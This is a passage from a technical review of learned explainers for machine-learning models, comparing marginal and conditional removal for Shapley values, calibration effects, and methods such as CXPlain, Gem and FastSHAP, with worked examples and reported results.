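Lundberg and Lee defined their Shapley values with conditional removal but computed them with marginal removal, which they justified as an approximation for independent features. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was right all along and that the definition was wrong. They distinguish a property of the patient from the number that someone enters into the model. The two thermometer readings have a common cause in the patient's body, but nothing connects the two entries in the computer, and a user can type in a fever for one and no fever for the other. Fixing some of the entries is therefore an intervention in Pearl's sense, and it leaves the distribution of the other entries unchanged:

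$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid \text{do}(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

The right-hand side is marginal removal. It requires no knowledge of causes in the world, because the only causal relationship involved is between the model's inputs and its output. Janzing and colleagues also tested linear models, where they took the true score of feature $j$ to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Marginal removal came closer to these scores than conditional removal, particularly for features with a coefficient of zero.

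Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional removal in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, but the average Shapley value for sex fell to zero under marginal removal. Conditional removal gave similar scores for both networks. A model can infer a person's sex from the other features without using the entry for sex, so a developer could hide a model's bias from an auditor who uses marginal removal.

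In their other main test, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial data points with 20 features, each a noisy reading of that point's hidden value, 0 or 1. In 1% of the points, the outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value. A model learned to detect the outliers with perfect accuracy, and a correct explanation had to give the five highest scores to the first five features. Under marginal removal, a quarter of the explanations were wrong with very little noise and two thirds with the most noise. Conditional removal made far fewer errors. Marginal removal failed because it combined features from points with different hidden values, which created new outliers during the calculation.

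Each side chose a standard of correctness that suits its own method. Janzing and colleagues use the model's coefficients as the truth, while Frye and colleagues use the process that generated the data. Marginal removal measures how the output changes when someone changes one input and leaves the others alone, which is what a developer needs to find a bug in the model. Conditional removal measures how much a feature reveals about the output, whether or not the model uses it, which is what a scientist needs to learn which measurements are informative.

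An auditor checking for discrimination has reason to use both marginal and conditional removal. A model may infer a person's sex from other features even when sex has a score of zero under marginal removal. A high Shapley value under conditional removal is not proof of such inference, because it can also reflect an ordinary correlation between sex and a feature such as occupation. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, nevertheless use only conditional removal, arguing that fixed values and marginal removal put too much weight on the model's algebraic form.

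Conditional removal also brings CXPlain's target closer to Granger's definition. If the target model is the best possible predictor, $F(x_S)$ is the best possible prediction from the remaining features, which is what Granger's comparison requires. Frye and colleagues checked this with a model that uses people's history with ten other drugs to predict whether they have taken LSD. They trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features, and the resulting scores agreed with those from conditional removal on the original model.

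### Surrogate models

A surrogate model gives an approximation to conditional removal without modelling the distribution of the features. To train one, a developer takes an input, hides a random set of its features behind a value that never occurs in the data, and trains the surrogate to reproduce the target model's prediction for the complete input. Over many inputs and random sets, the training minimises

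$$\mathbb{E}_{X,S}\Big[\ell\big(f(X),\; F(X_S)\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is a loss such as squared error or cross-entropy. The surrogate cannot know the hidden features, so its best strategy is to output the average prediction for all inputs that share the visible ones, which is exactly the conditional expectation. The choice of which features to hide must not depend on the input, because otherwise the choice itself would reveal something about the hidden values. Training needs no correct answers, and afterwards each removal takes only one pass through the surrogate.

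Covert and colleagues compared surrogates with other removal methods on census data with 12 features, few enough to train a separate model for every subset as a reference. The surrogate's explanations were closest to the reference on average, but it occasionally made large errors. Replacing features with means, or with random values spread evenly over their range, gave very different explanations. A developer who can still influence the target model's training can instead hide random features during it, so that the model learns to treat the placeholder as missing information.

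The choice between zeros and a surrogate also affects which explanations score best in tests. Covert and colleagues ranked the pixels in 100 images of digits by Shapley values, computed once with zeros and once with a surrogate. They then removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured the classifier's average loss, where a higher loss indicates a better ranking. When the test replaced pixels with zeros, the loss was 10.29 for the ranking based on zeros and 4.44 for the one based on the surrogate. When the test used the surrogate, the losses were 0.47 and 3.15, respectively. A user therefore can't choose a removal method by running such a test, because the test already uses one.

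### Off-distribution inputs and calibration

Fixed values and marginal removal often produce off-distribution inputs, such as a photograph with a black square or a record that combines a newborn's weight with an adult's height. Training does not ensure that the model makes sensible predictions on such inputs. A black square can even count as evidence, for example if the classifier has learned to associate black squares with chessboards. Jain and colleagues studied this problem in 2022 as missingness bias, in which the sign that something is missing shifts the prediction, in addition to any effect of the lost information.

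Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, studied one measurable part of the damage. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Let $v(S)$ be the amount by which the features in $S$ lower the average cross-entropy loss, compared with removing everything. Decker and colleagues prove that

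$$v(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset\big) + I(f_S; Y) - \text{CE}(f_S).$$

Here $f_S$ is the model's prediction when only the features in $S$ remain. The first term is the distance between the true class frequencies and the prediction with every feature removed, so it does not depend on $S$. The mutual information $I(f_S; Y)$ measures how much the prediction reduces uncertainty about the correct answer, and $\text{CE}(f_S)$ is the calibration error.

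Subtracting $v$ without feature $i$ from $v$ with all features gives the average of CXPlain's loss difference:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i] = \big[I(f; Y) - I(f_{\setminus i}; Y)\big] + \big[\text{CE}(f_{\setminus i}) - \text{CE}(f)\big].$$

The first bracket is the information lost with the feature, which is what the score should measure. The second is the loss of calibration caused by the removal itself. For example, a patch of sky that reveals nothing about the object in a photograph can still get a positive score if blanking it makes the classifier overconfident.

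To reduce this error, Decker and colleagues developed ReCalX, a variant of temperature scaling. Ordinary temperature scaling divides the classifier's raw class scores by a number $T$ before converting them to probabilities, which makes the classifier less confident when $T$ is above 1. A developer normally chooses one $T$ using intact inputs. ReCalX instead divides the proportion of features removed into ranges and chooses a separate $T$ for each. For each range, it uses ten altered copies of each of 200 inputs. The table gives the largest calibration error at any level of removal for four image classifiers, with removed features replaced by zeros.

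| Classifier | Original | Ordinary temperature scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Ordinary temperature scaling made the ViT classifier worse, so good calibration on intact images does not carry over to altered ones. On tabular data, ReCalX reduced the largest error by 7% to 92%.

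The explanations also improved, but by less. On a dataset of electricity prices, removing the three features with the highest Shapley values and retraining the model raised its loss by 24% with the original ranking and 33% with the ReCalX ranking. Explanations also changed less under tiny changes to the image. For ResNet50 with zeros, the average sensitivity of single-feature removal fell from 0.965 to 0.825. Decker and colleagues also prove a limit on how far poor calibration can distort one explanation, but it is too loose to be useful. At 95% confidence, its constant term alone is 4.9, while the squared difference between two Shapley values for a probability cannot exceed 4.

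ReCalX would probably help CXPlain less than it helps methods that remove many features at once. CXPlain always removes one feature, so every removal for an input gets the same $T$. With two classes, applying the same $T$ cannot change how the features rank within a prediction, although it changes their shares of the importance. ReCalX also never changes which class is the most probable. If a black square makes a classifier mistake a dog for a chessboard, the recalibrated classifier makes the same mistake with more appropriate confidence.

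### Errors that the explainer inherits

CXPlain's explainer learns to predict the scores that the removal method produced, including any errors in them. Suppose removing three patches should raise the loss by 0.4, 0.1 and 0, but covering each patch with a black square adds another 0.1 because of missingness bias. The correct shares are 0.80, 0.20 and 0, but the explainer trains on 0.63, 0.25 and 0.13. Random errors partly cancel out over many training inputs, but when an error occurs every time, more training data only helps the explainer reproduce it more precisely. Testing the explainer on held-out inputs does not expose this error, because the same removal method produced their scores.

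Slow removal methods, such as averaging over 100 replacement values or filling gaps with a generative model, are more practical with a learned explainer because the developer needs them only to prepare the training data.

### Grouping pixels into blocks

Removing blocks of pixels takes far fewer evaluations of the target model than removing pixels one by one. Preparing a training image takes one evaluation for each pixel or block removed, plus one for the intact image. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is 50,177 evaluations with single pixels, 197 with blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, and 50 with blocks of 32 by 32. Some methods instead remove superpixels, which are irregular regions of similar colour that follow the outlines of objects better than squares do.

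The score of a large block is generally not the sum of the scores of the smaller blocks inside it. If a classifier can recognise a dog from either ear, a block that covers both ears can get a high score even though each half, covering one ear, scores zero. Removing large blocks reveals more of this redundancy but does not show which part of a block matters. It also leaves a larger hole, which takes the image further from the training data. Shares from different block sizes are not comparable, because the average share is 1/196 with small blocks and 1/49 with large ones.

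Features in tables can also be grouped, which can make the choice between marginal and conditional removal matter less. If a developer removes both thermometer readings together, the rest of the record doesn't reveal the fever, and the prediction falls from 1 to 0.5 under either method. The score then measures the importance of the fever and no longer shows which thermometer the model uses.

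## Training the explainer

CXPlain first computes the target shares for $N$ labelled inputs, which takes the $N(d+1)$ evaluations of the target model counted earlier. It then trains the explainer to predict these shares from the input alone. To explain a new prediction, a user passes the input through the explainer once, without needing the correct answer or querying the target model again.

### The training objective

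The explainer's last layer produces one number $z_i$ for each feature, and a softmax function converts these numbers into importance scores:

$$g_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{d} e^{z_j}}.$$

The scores are all positive and add up to 1, so this kind of explainer cannot mark a feature as harmful, and it gives even an irrelevant feature a small positive score.

Training minimises the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the target shares $\omega$ and the explainer's scores $g$:

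$$D_{\text{KL}}(\omega \,\|\, g) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \omega_i \ln \frac{\omega_i}{g_i(x)}.$$

Features with a target share of zero contribute nothing to the sum. The divergence is zero when the scores equal the shares and positive otherwise. For the flu patient with target shares of 0.77, 0.23 and 0, an explainer that outputs 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 has a divergence of 0.13.

A reviewer of Schwab and Karlen's paper asked why they had not used the Euclidean distance between the two sets of numbers. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimising the squared Euclidean distance or the KL divergence leads to the same scores. In practice the explainer makes errors, and the two measures penalise them differently. Suppose the target shares are 0.80, 0.20 and 0. If the explainer moves 0.19 from the first feature to the irrelevant third one, the KL divergence is 0.22. If it instead moves 0.19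 from the second feature to the first, leaving the second with only 0.01, the KL divergence is 0.43, but the squared Euclidean distance is the same as before.

The KL divergence therefore penalises an explainer especially heavily for assigning almost no importance to a feature with a real effect. Schwab and Karlen suggest that their objective strongly penalises importance placed outside the relevant regions of an image, and that this may be why CXPlain's maps looked more focused than those of other methods. The formula supports this only indirectly, because importance placed on an irrelevant region increases the loss only by leaving less for the relevant ones.

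### Networks for images and text

Any supervised model that accepts a custom training objective could serve as the explainer, but Schwab and Karlen tested only neural networks. Their default is a multilayer perceptron, a network in which every unit of one layer feeds into every unit of the next. For images they also tried a U-net, a convolutional network designed for segmentation, which means assigning each pixel to an object. Its first half shrinks the image in steps while extracting patterns, and its second half enlarges the result into a map. They reasoned that explanation resembles segmentation because both assign a value to each part of the image.

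For their two image tests, Schwab and Karlen divided digit images of 28 by 28 pixels into blocks of 2 by 2, and photographs of gorillas and zebras of 224 by 224 pixels into blocks of 16 by 16. In both tests, the explainer outputs a 14 by 14 map of scores, and each training image requires 197 evaluations of the target model. They chose the network's width and its dropout rate (the share of units switched off at random during training) from five random settings, using a separate validation set. The chosen perceptron had two hidden layers of 126 units each. Training stopped once the validation loss had failed to improve for 12 passes through the data.

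In a third experiment, Schwab and Karlen used CXPlain to explain a random forest instead of a neural network. The forest had 64 decision trees and classified Twitter messages as positive or negative with 76.32% accuracy. The dataset had 100,000 messages, 60% of them for training. To remove a feature, they deleted the word from the message. The explainer was a perceptron with one hidden layer of 162 units.

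The forest received only a count of each word in a message, while the explainer received that message's words in order, as a sequence of up to 96 numbers. An explainer can thus use whatever representation makes the removal effects easiest to predict. But the extra information can mislead it. The forest cannot distinguish "not good, just cheap" from "good, not just cheap", so each word has the same removal effect in both, and the explainer has to learn from examples that the order makes no difference.

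This experiment is weak evidence that the explainer learned what this particular forest relied on. Schwab and Karlen judged the results by eye and found high scores for words with positive or negative connotations, but such words would look plausible in an explanation of almost any sentiment classifier.

### What the explainer converges to

The target shares depend on both the input and the correct answer, but the explainer receives only the input. If the same record can belong to a patient with flu or to one without it, the explainer has to give both patients the same scores. The scores that minimise the average divergence are the average shares, weighted by the probability of each answer:

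$$\bar\omega_i(x) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\, \omega_i(x, y).$$

The reason is that the expected divergence for an input splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\omega \,\|\, g)\big] = D_{\text{KL}}(\bar\omega \,\|\, g) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\omega \,\|\, \bar\omega)\big].$$

Training the explainer can reduce only the first part, which is zero when $g$ equals $\bar\omega$. The second part measures how much the shares differ between the possible answers.

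Suppose an input has two features and two possible answers, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The first feature's share is 0.8 under the first answer and 0.3 under the second. The best possible score for that feature is

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.65,$$

which is not the correct share under either answer. The average divergence for such inputs is 0.11 even with a perfect explainer. A developer who finds a divergence of 0.11 on held-out data therefore can't tell from that number whether the explainer is poor or the answers are hard to predict from the input.

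This averaging hardly matters for the gorillas and zebras, because the picture almost always determines the correct label. It matters more in medicine, where patients with identical records can have different diseases.

### Learning against direct computation

In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, Schwab and Karlen conceded that computing feature importance directly is better when the correct answers are known, for example while debugging a model, because it involves no uncertainty. They argued for training an explainer because the answers are usually missing when the model is in use.

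That argument is weaker than it looks, because the model's own prediction can take the place of the missing answer. If $c$ is the class that the model predicts and $p_c$ is its probability for that class, the removal effect under cross-entropy becomes

$$\Delta_i = \ln p_c(x) - \ln p_c(x_{\setminus i}).$$

This takes $d+1$ evaluations for each input and requires neither labels nor training.

The scores then measure how much a feature supported the model's answer rather than how much it helped the model towards the correct one. The two measures agree whenever the prediction is right. For the patient without flu whose predicted flu probability was 0.90, the original target gave all the importance to C when negative differences were set to zero. The new target gives 0.77 to A and 0.23 to B, the features that misled the model. In regression, the substitution turns the removal effect into the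 squared change in the output, so it no longer shows whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction.

To stay closer to the original target, a user can compute the shares for every possible answer and average them, weighted by the model's probabilities. This takes no extra evaluations, because each prediction already includes a probability for every class. For the patient above, the averages are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. If the model's probabilities are correct for that input, these averages equal the output of a perfect explainer.

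Missing labels alone therefore do not justify training an explainer. A trained explainer reduces computation at the time of use, because it needs one pass, while computing an image map directly takes 197 evaluations of the target model. This matters to someone who explains millions of predictions, uses a slow removal method or pays for each query. A doctor who wants to understand one prediction can usually wait for the direct computation.

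### Errors that learning adds

A network that is too small or badly suited to the data cannot represent the relationship between inputs and shares. On the digits, the U-net's scores were significantly more accurate than the perceptron's, although both learned from the same targets. At least part of the perceptron's error therefore came from the choice of network.

Limited data causes a different error. Each training input comes with only one answer, so the explainer has to estimate the average share from similar inputs. With few similar inputs, the estimate may reflect chance variation in the sample.

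The choice of training data can also bias the targets. The CXPlain software guide tells users to fit the explainer on the target model's training data. Many models, including random forests with deep trees, predict their own training data far better than new data. The explainer then learns from predictions that are unusually confident and almost always right, so its scores may not suit the model's less certain predictions on new data. A developer can avoid this by computing the targets on labelled data held out from the target model's training.

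The explainer can make more serious errors on inputs unlike any in its training set. If a hospital trains an explainer on adults and later uses it for newborns, the explainer applies what it learned from adults. It does not query the target model, so its output does not show when the model behaves differently for newborns. The softmax still produces scores that add up to 1 and look like any other explanation. The same problem arises when a developer updates the target model but keeps the old explainer.

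Rare failures are hard to explain for the same reason. One reviewer argued that people most need explanations for outliers and mistakes, and that it is hard to guarantee that an explainer matches the target model in those cases. Schwab and Karlen's main tests can't show whether theirs does, because at the accuracies they report, a sample of 100 test images would contain about three mistakes by the gorilla and zebra classifier and probably none by the digit classifier.

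The explainer is rarely needed for a known failure, however, because someone who knows that a prediction was wrong usually also knows the correct answer and can compute CXPlain's exact target with $d+1$ evaluations. The risk is that a plausible explanation might make a wrong prediction look trustworthy when nobody has noticed the error yet. Developers can estimate this risk by computing the shares directly for a sample of recent inputs and comparing them with the explainer's scores.

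### Gem: a learned explainer for graphs

*Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Lin, Lan and Li, 2021) applies the same idea to graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges. In a molecule, for example, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. A graph neural network updates its description of each node by combining it with those of neighbouring nodes, then uses the result to classify single nodes or the whole graph. The paper's explainer, Gem, scores the edges and returns a small subgraph that should be enough to produce the same prediction.

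Lin and colleagues prepare the training targets in a process they call distillation:

1. Delete each edge separately and record the rise in the target model's loss, as in CXPlain.
2. Sort the edges by this rise and go through them again, starting with the least important. If deleting an edge from what remains of the graph does not raise the loss, discard it permanently. Otherwise keep it, and use the size of the rise as its weight.
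3. Delete the edges with the lowest weights until about $K$ remain, where $K$ is a number the user chooses.

If the explanation has to be in one piece, as with a functional group in a molecule, the program keeps only the largest connected part after each deletion. (The published pseudocode subtracts the losses in the opposite order when it sets the weights, which would discard the most important edges first and is probably a misprint.)

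The second pass partly solves CXPlain's problem with redundant features. If either of two edges is enough for the prediction, Gem discards the first, after which deleting the second raises the loss, so Gem keeps the second. The sorting order determines which edge is kept, and the explanation doesn't show that the other would have done just as well. The second pass also roughly doubles the number of evaluations.

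Gem's explainer has three graph layers that turn each node into a list of 16 numbers. To score the edge between two nodes, it multiplies their lists number by number, adds up the products and maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Lin and colleagues trained it with the squared error between these scores and the distilled weights. The best output under squared error is again an average over the possible answers. For node classification, the input must also identify the node whose prediction is being explained, so each node carries a label giving its distance from that node.

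The tests measured how often the target model made the same prediction from the subgraph as from the complete graph. One artificial dataset was a random network of 300 nodes with 80 house-shaped groups of five nodes attached, and the model had to identify each node's position in a house. With five-edge subgraphs, Gem preserved 93.4% of the predictions, compared with 82.4% for GNNExplainer, which runs a new optimisation for each prediction, and 71.9% for PGExplainer, a learned explainer that needs access to the target model's internal node descriptions. Lin and colleagues report a 30% improvement over GNNExplainer here, but by their figures it is 13%, and 30% is the improvement over PGExplainer.

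Gem's advantage mostly disappeared on real molecules. The MUTAG dataset contains 4,337 molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations in *Salmonella* bacteria, and NCI1 contains 4,110 compounds tested against cancer cells. The table shows the percentage of predictions that each kind of subgraph preserved.

| Dataset | Edges kept | Distilled targets | Gem's explainer | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
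| MUTAG | 15 | 90.7 | 66.3 | 67.1 |
| MUTAG | 30 | 95.8 | 83.4 | 80.9 |
| NCI1 | 15 | 82.0 | 56.9 | 59.3 |
| NCI1 | 30 | 97.1 | 72.8 | 72.0 |

The gap of 12 to 25 percentage points between the distilled targets and the trained explainer gives a rough idea of how much accuracy can be lost in training. It is only rough because Lin and colleagues do not state which molecules they used to measure the distilled targets, and because distillation, unlike the explainer, uses the correct answers. But the gap is much larger than the difference between Gem and GNNExplainer. For these molecules, a user who could run the direct computation would probably get better explanations from it than from either explainer.

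### Later graph explainers

*ACGAN-GNNExplainer* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) still deletes edges, but its target is the change in the model's predicted probability rather than in its loss. The explainer receives the predicted class along with the graph. If the probability is the one for that class, the target no longer depends on an unknown answer, so the explainer does not have to average over several answers.

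They also added a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the explainer's subgraphs from those obtained by deleting edges, while the explainer learns to produce subgraphs that the discriminator misclassifies. They then added a penalty that grows with the difference between the target model's output on the subgraph and its output on the complete graph. This penalty trains the explainer to preserve the prediction even where the single-edge targets are poor. But training with it by gradient descent requires gradients from the target model, which Gem does not need.

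Li and colleagues compared their explainer with GNNExplainer, Gem and OrphicX, a 2022 successor to Gem that looks for causal factors in a compressed description of the graph. On NCI1, with half the edges kept, the new explainer preserved 65.7% of the predictions, against 59.6% for GNNExplainer, 56.5% for Gem and 56.2% for OrphicX. On the mutagenicity data, it tied with GNNExplainer at 61.8%. On the artificial houses with five edges, Gem did better, with 94.1% against the new explainer's 79.4%. For wrong predictions, Li and colleagues give only one example, a molecule for which they consider only their explainer's explanation correct.

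Behnam and Wang (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Causal Explanation via Neural Causal Models*, reject the Granger approach because, they argue, it shows only that one variable helps to predict another, not which one causes the other. Their method, CXGNN, assumes a causal model in Pearl's sense around each node, trains a small neural network to estimate the effects of interventions in that model, and returns the subgraph around the highest-scoring node. It repeats this training for every node of every new graph, so it is slower than a learned explainer.

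Behnam and Wang also tested whether explanations recover the part of a graph that determines its label. On 500 artificial graphs with a house attached, Gem's subgraphs included 98.2% of the house's nodes on average, but only 39.2% of the nodes in those subgraphs belonged to the house. Gem found exactly the house in 0.8% of the graphs, and CXGNN did so in all of them. On two sets of real molecules, Gem had no exact matches. CXGNN scored 67% and 75%, but under a looser rule that accepted any part of the true subgraph with at least 60% of its size.

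These results do not show that CXGNN explains the target model better. It is trained with a label for each node, and in the artificial graphs that label records whether the node belongs to the house, which is also the correct answer in the test. The method uses nothing from the target model except, at most, its predicted label. If the target model had learned to recognise the tree that a house is usually attached to, a faithful explanation would highlight the tree, but it would be scored as wrong in this test.

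## Learning Shapley values instead of single removals

When either the cough or the fever is enough for the prediction, Shapley values credit both, which single removals fail to do. But CXPlain computes all its targets before training starts, and exact Shapley values require far too many evaluations of the target model for that. For an image divided into 196 blocks, single-removal targets take 197 evaluations, while exact Shapley values take $2^{196}$, or about $10^{59}$. Even for a table with 12 features, the count rises from 13 to 4,096 for each training input.

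### FastSHAP

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train an explainer to output Shapley values without computing a single one beforehand. They start from the regression behind KernelSHAP. For one input and one class, the Shapley values are the numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\big(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\big)^2\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset).$$

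Here $v(S)$ is the model's output for that class when only the features in $S$ are present, and the random subset $S$ is drawn with probabilities proportional to the KernelSHAP weights. The difference $v(S) - v(\emptyset)$ is how much the features in $S$ change the output, and the sum of their scores should be as close to it as possible. The constraint makes all the scores together account for the whole prediction.

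If the only symptoms are a cough and a fever, $S$ contains one or the other with equal probability, and either is enough to raise the output by 1. The constraint requires the two scores to add up to 1, and the average squared error is then smallest when each score is one half, its Shapley value. This minimum is 0.25 rather than zero because matching both subsets would require both scores to be 1, which would break the constraint.

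FastSHAP replaces the numbers $\phi_i$ with the outputs of a neural network with weights $\theta$, and averages the same error over inputs $x$ and classes $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\big(v_{x,y}(S) - v_{x,y}(\emptyset) - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\big)^2\Big].$$

In each training step, the program draws an input, a class and a subset of features. It computes the model's output for the subset, adds up the explainer's scores for those features, and adjusts the explainer's weights to reduce the squared difference. By default, $v$ comes from a surrogate model, so each subset takes only one pass. Training needs no labels because the loss doesn't use the correct answer. The explainer produces separate scores for each class, so it doesn't have to average over the possible answers as CXPlain's explainer does.

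The network's scores must also satisfy the constraint. FastSHAP enforces it by spreading any shortfall evenly over the features:

$$\phi_i \;\leftarrow\; \phi_i + \frac{1}{d}\Big(v(N) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{j=1}^{d}\phi_j\Big).$$

If three scores add up to 0.8 but the output rises by 0.9, the correction raises each score by 0.033. This never moves the scores further from the true Shapley values. The true values satisfy the constraint, and the correction moves the scores to the nearest point that also does, so by the Pythagorean theorem the squared distance to the true values shrinks by the square of the distance moved. On census data, the average distance from the true values was 0.050 without the correction, 0.041 when Jethani and colleagues applied it only to the finished explainer, and 0.023 when they also applied it during training.

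Under this constraint, the best possible explainer outputs exact Shapley values. The loss is an average of separate regression problems, one for each combination of input and class. A flexible enough network can choose its scores for each combination independently, so it minimizes the loss by solving every problem, and each problem's only solution is the Shapley values. The argument assumes unlimited data and perfect training. It also assumes that the Shapley values change continuously with the input, since a neural network can only approximate sudden jumps. A decision tree's output has such jumps, but a neural surrogate smooths them.

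A single subset gives a very noisy training signal, so Jethani and colleagues used 32 to 64 subsets for each input in their tests on tabular data. They also paired each subset with its complement, so every feature appears in exactly one of the two. Both changes brought the scores closer to the true values.

### One pass against hundreds of evaluations

Jethani and colleagues compared FastSHAP with methods that sample new subsets for each prediction. They used four datasets with 12 to 96 features: census records, a bank's marketing campaign, company bankruptcies and online news articles. They treated the values KernelSHAP converged to as the truth. For the census, bankruptcy and news data, the table shows how many model evaluations per prediction each sampling method needed to match the accuracy of a single FastSHAP pass.

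| Sampling method | Evaluations to match FastSHAP |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200 to 2,000 |
| KernelSHAP with paired subsets | 250 to 1,000 |
| Random orders of the features | 300 to 1,000 |
| Random orders in offsetting pairs | 200 to 500 |

On the marketing data, they repeated the comparison with three removal methods: a surrogate, marginal removal and fixed values. The sampling methods needed between 200 and nearly 1,000 evaluations with all three, so FastSHAP's advantage doesn't depend on the surrogate.

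These counts exclude training. Training stopped only after ten passes through the data without improvement, so the explainers trained for at least ten passes. With 32 to 64 subsets per pass, each training input required at least 320 to 640 subsets, roughly what direct sampling needs for the same accuracy. Like CXPlain, FastSHAP therefore saves model evaluations on new inputs rather than training inputs. The comparison also measures only how well FastSHAP reproduces the Shapley values of the chosen $v$, which include any error in the surrogate.

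### Learning from noisy targets

Computing the targets first, as CXPlain does, can also work for Shapley values if the targets are estimates that take little compute. In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) train an ordinary regression model on such estimates with squared error. This works because the output that minimises the expected squared error is the average of the targets, so if the estimates are unbiased (right on average), their errors cancel out over many similar inputs.

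One such estimate comes from adding the features in a single random order and recording each change in the output. For the patient with a cough and a fever, the targets are 1 for whichever symptom comes first and 0 for the other. Over many similar patients, these targets average out to the correct value of one half, although each one is wrong. A single order takes $d+1$ evaluations, as many as CXPlain's single removals, so a developer could train on unbiased but very noisy estimates of Shapley values instead of exact removal effects without using more evaluations.

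To show what happens when the estimates are not right on average, Covert and colleagues compare two losses. $\mathcal{L}$ is the explainer's average squared distance from the true values, which nobody can compute without knowing them, and $\tilde{\mathcal{L}}$ is its average squared distance from the noisy targets. $N$ is the variance of the targets, and $B$ is their squared bias, the squared distance between the average target and the truth. Then

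$$\Big(\sqrt{\tilde{\mathcal{L}} - N} - \sqrt{B}\Big)^2 \;\le\; \mathcal{L} \;\le\; \Big(\sqrt{\tilde{\mathcal{L}} - N} + \sqrt{B}\Big)^2.$$

The proof first splits $\tilde{\mathcal{L}}$ into the variance, which no explainer can reduce, and the explainer's squared distance from the average target. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the explainer and the truth is at least the difference, and at most the sum, of their distances from the average target. If those distances are 0.1 and 0.2, the true squared error lies between 0.01 and 0.09. When the targets are unbiased, $B$ is zero and the bound becomes an equation, $\mathcal{L} = \tilde{\mathcal{L}} - N$. With biased targets, even a perfectly trained explainer has an error of $B$, no matter how many inputs it is trained on.

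Variance in the training targets slows the explainer's learning but doesn't change what it ultimately learns. For a linear explainer, Covert and colleagues prove an upper bound on the remaining error that is inversely proportional to the number of training steps and rises with the variance of the targets. They expect neural networks to behave similarly but warn that extreme noise could make training ineffective.

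One experiment compared explainers trained on estimates from SGD-Shapley, which is biased, from KernelSHAP, and from random orders. SGD-Shapley's individual estimates often had the lowest squared error, but the explainer trained on them was poor, while the other two did well. A developer who chooses an estimator by the accuracy of its individual estimates can therefore choose the wrong one for training. KernelSHAP also has some bias, but this shrinks as the number of subsets grows.

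The main speed test used 9,469 training photographs, each divided into 196 patches. With targets based on as few as 512 subsets per image, the explainer's scores were much more accurate than the targets. Across the settings tested, its accuracy matched that of KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 subsets per image, about ten times as many as were used to compute the targets. Training added very little computation, with one pass through the data equivalent to evaluating 3.65 more subsets per image.

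Covert and colleagues also compared direct estimation with learning using the same total amount of computation, about 2,440 subsets per image. Learning had the lower error for every dataset size from 250 to 10,000 images, and its advantage grew with the number of images. Training an explainer on noisy targets therefore improves the scores of the training inputs, by pooling information from similar ones, as well as providing scores for new inputs. If the targets were exact, it would only help with new inputs, because the training inputs would already have correct scores.

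The same approach works for other quantities that have unbiased estimates. Data Shapley, for instance, values each training example by its average effect on a model's accuracy when it is added to random subsets of the training data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, estimates from five random subsets had a correlation of 0.58 with the true values, while predictions from a network trained on these estimates had a correlation of 0.81. The approach also improved estimates of LIME scores and Banzhaf values (which are like Shapley values but weight all subsets equally). Both were harder to learn because their scale varies from one input to the next.

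Covert and colleagues argue that FastSHAP's loss may become less effective as the number of features grows, because a small excess in the loss can then hide a large error in the scores. For scores that satisfy the constraint, the excess over the minimum works out to

$$\frac{\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2}{2\left(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac{1}{d-1}\right)},$$

where $\hat\phi$ are the explainer's scores and $\phi$ the true ones. The denominator is 5.7 for 10 features and 11.7 for 196, so the same excess corresponds to only about twice the squared error. That is a slow decline, and it fits their own finding that FastSHAP and stochastic amortization were similarly accurate on the photographs when given equal computation. The stronger argument for noisy targets is that they need no special loss and work with any unbiased estimator.

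### Noise in CXPlain's shares

CXPlain's targets contain no sampling noise if the removal method is deterministic, such as setting features to zero. Marginal removal draws replacement values at random, so the removal effects are only estimates. Even if these estimates are unbiased, the shares are generally biased, because each share is a ratio of two noisy quantities.

Suppose feature A always has a removal effect of 0.4, while the estimate for feature B is 0 or 0.4 with equal probability. B's true effect is the average, 0.2, so its correct share is 0.2/0.6, or one third. But its estimated share is either 0 or 0.5, which averages 0.25. CXPlain's explainer converges to the average target under its KL objective too, so it learns shares of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B instead of 0.67 and 0.33. Training on more inputs does not reduce this bias, but averaging B's effect over more replacement values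 does. With two independent draws, B's average share is 0.29, which halves the bias.

If the errors of different features are independent and fairly small, the average estimated share is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\omega_i] \approx \omega_i + \frac{\omega_i\,\sigma_T^2 - \sigma_i^2}{T^2},$$

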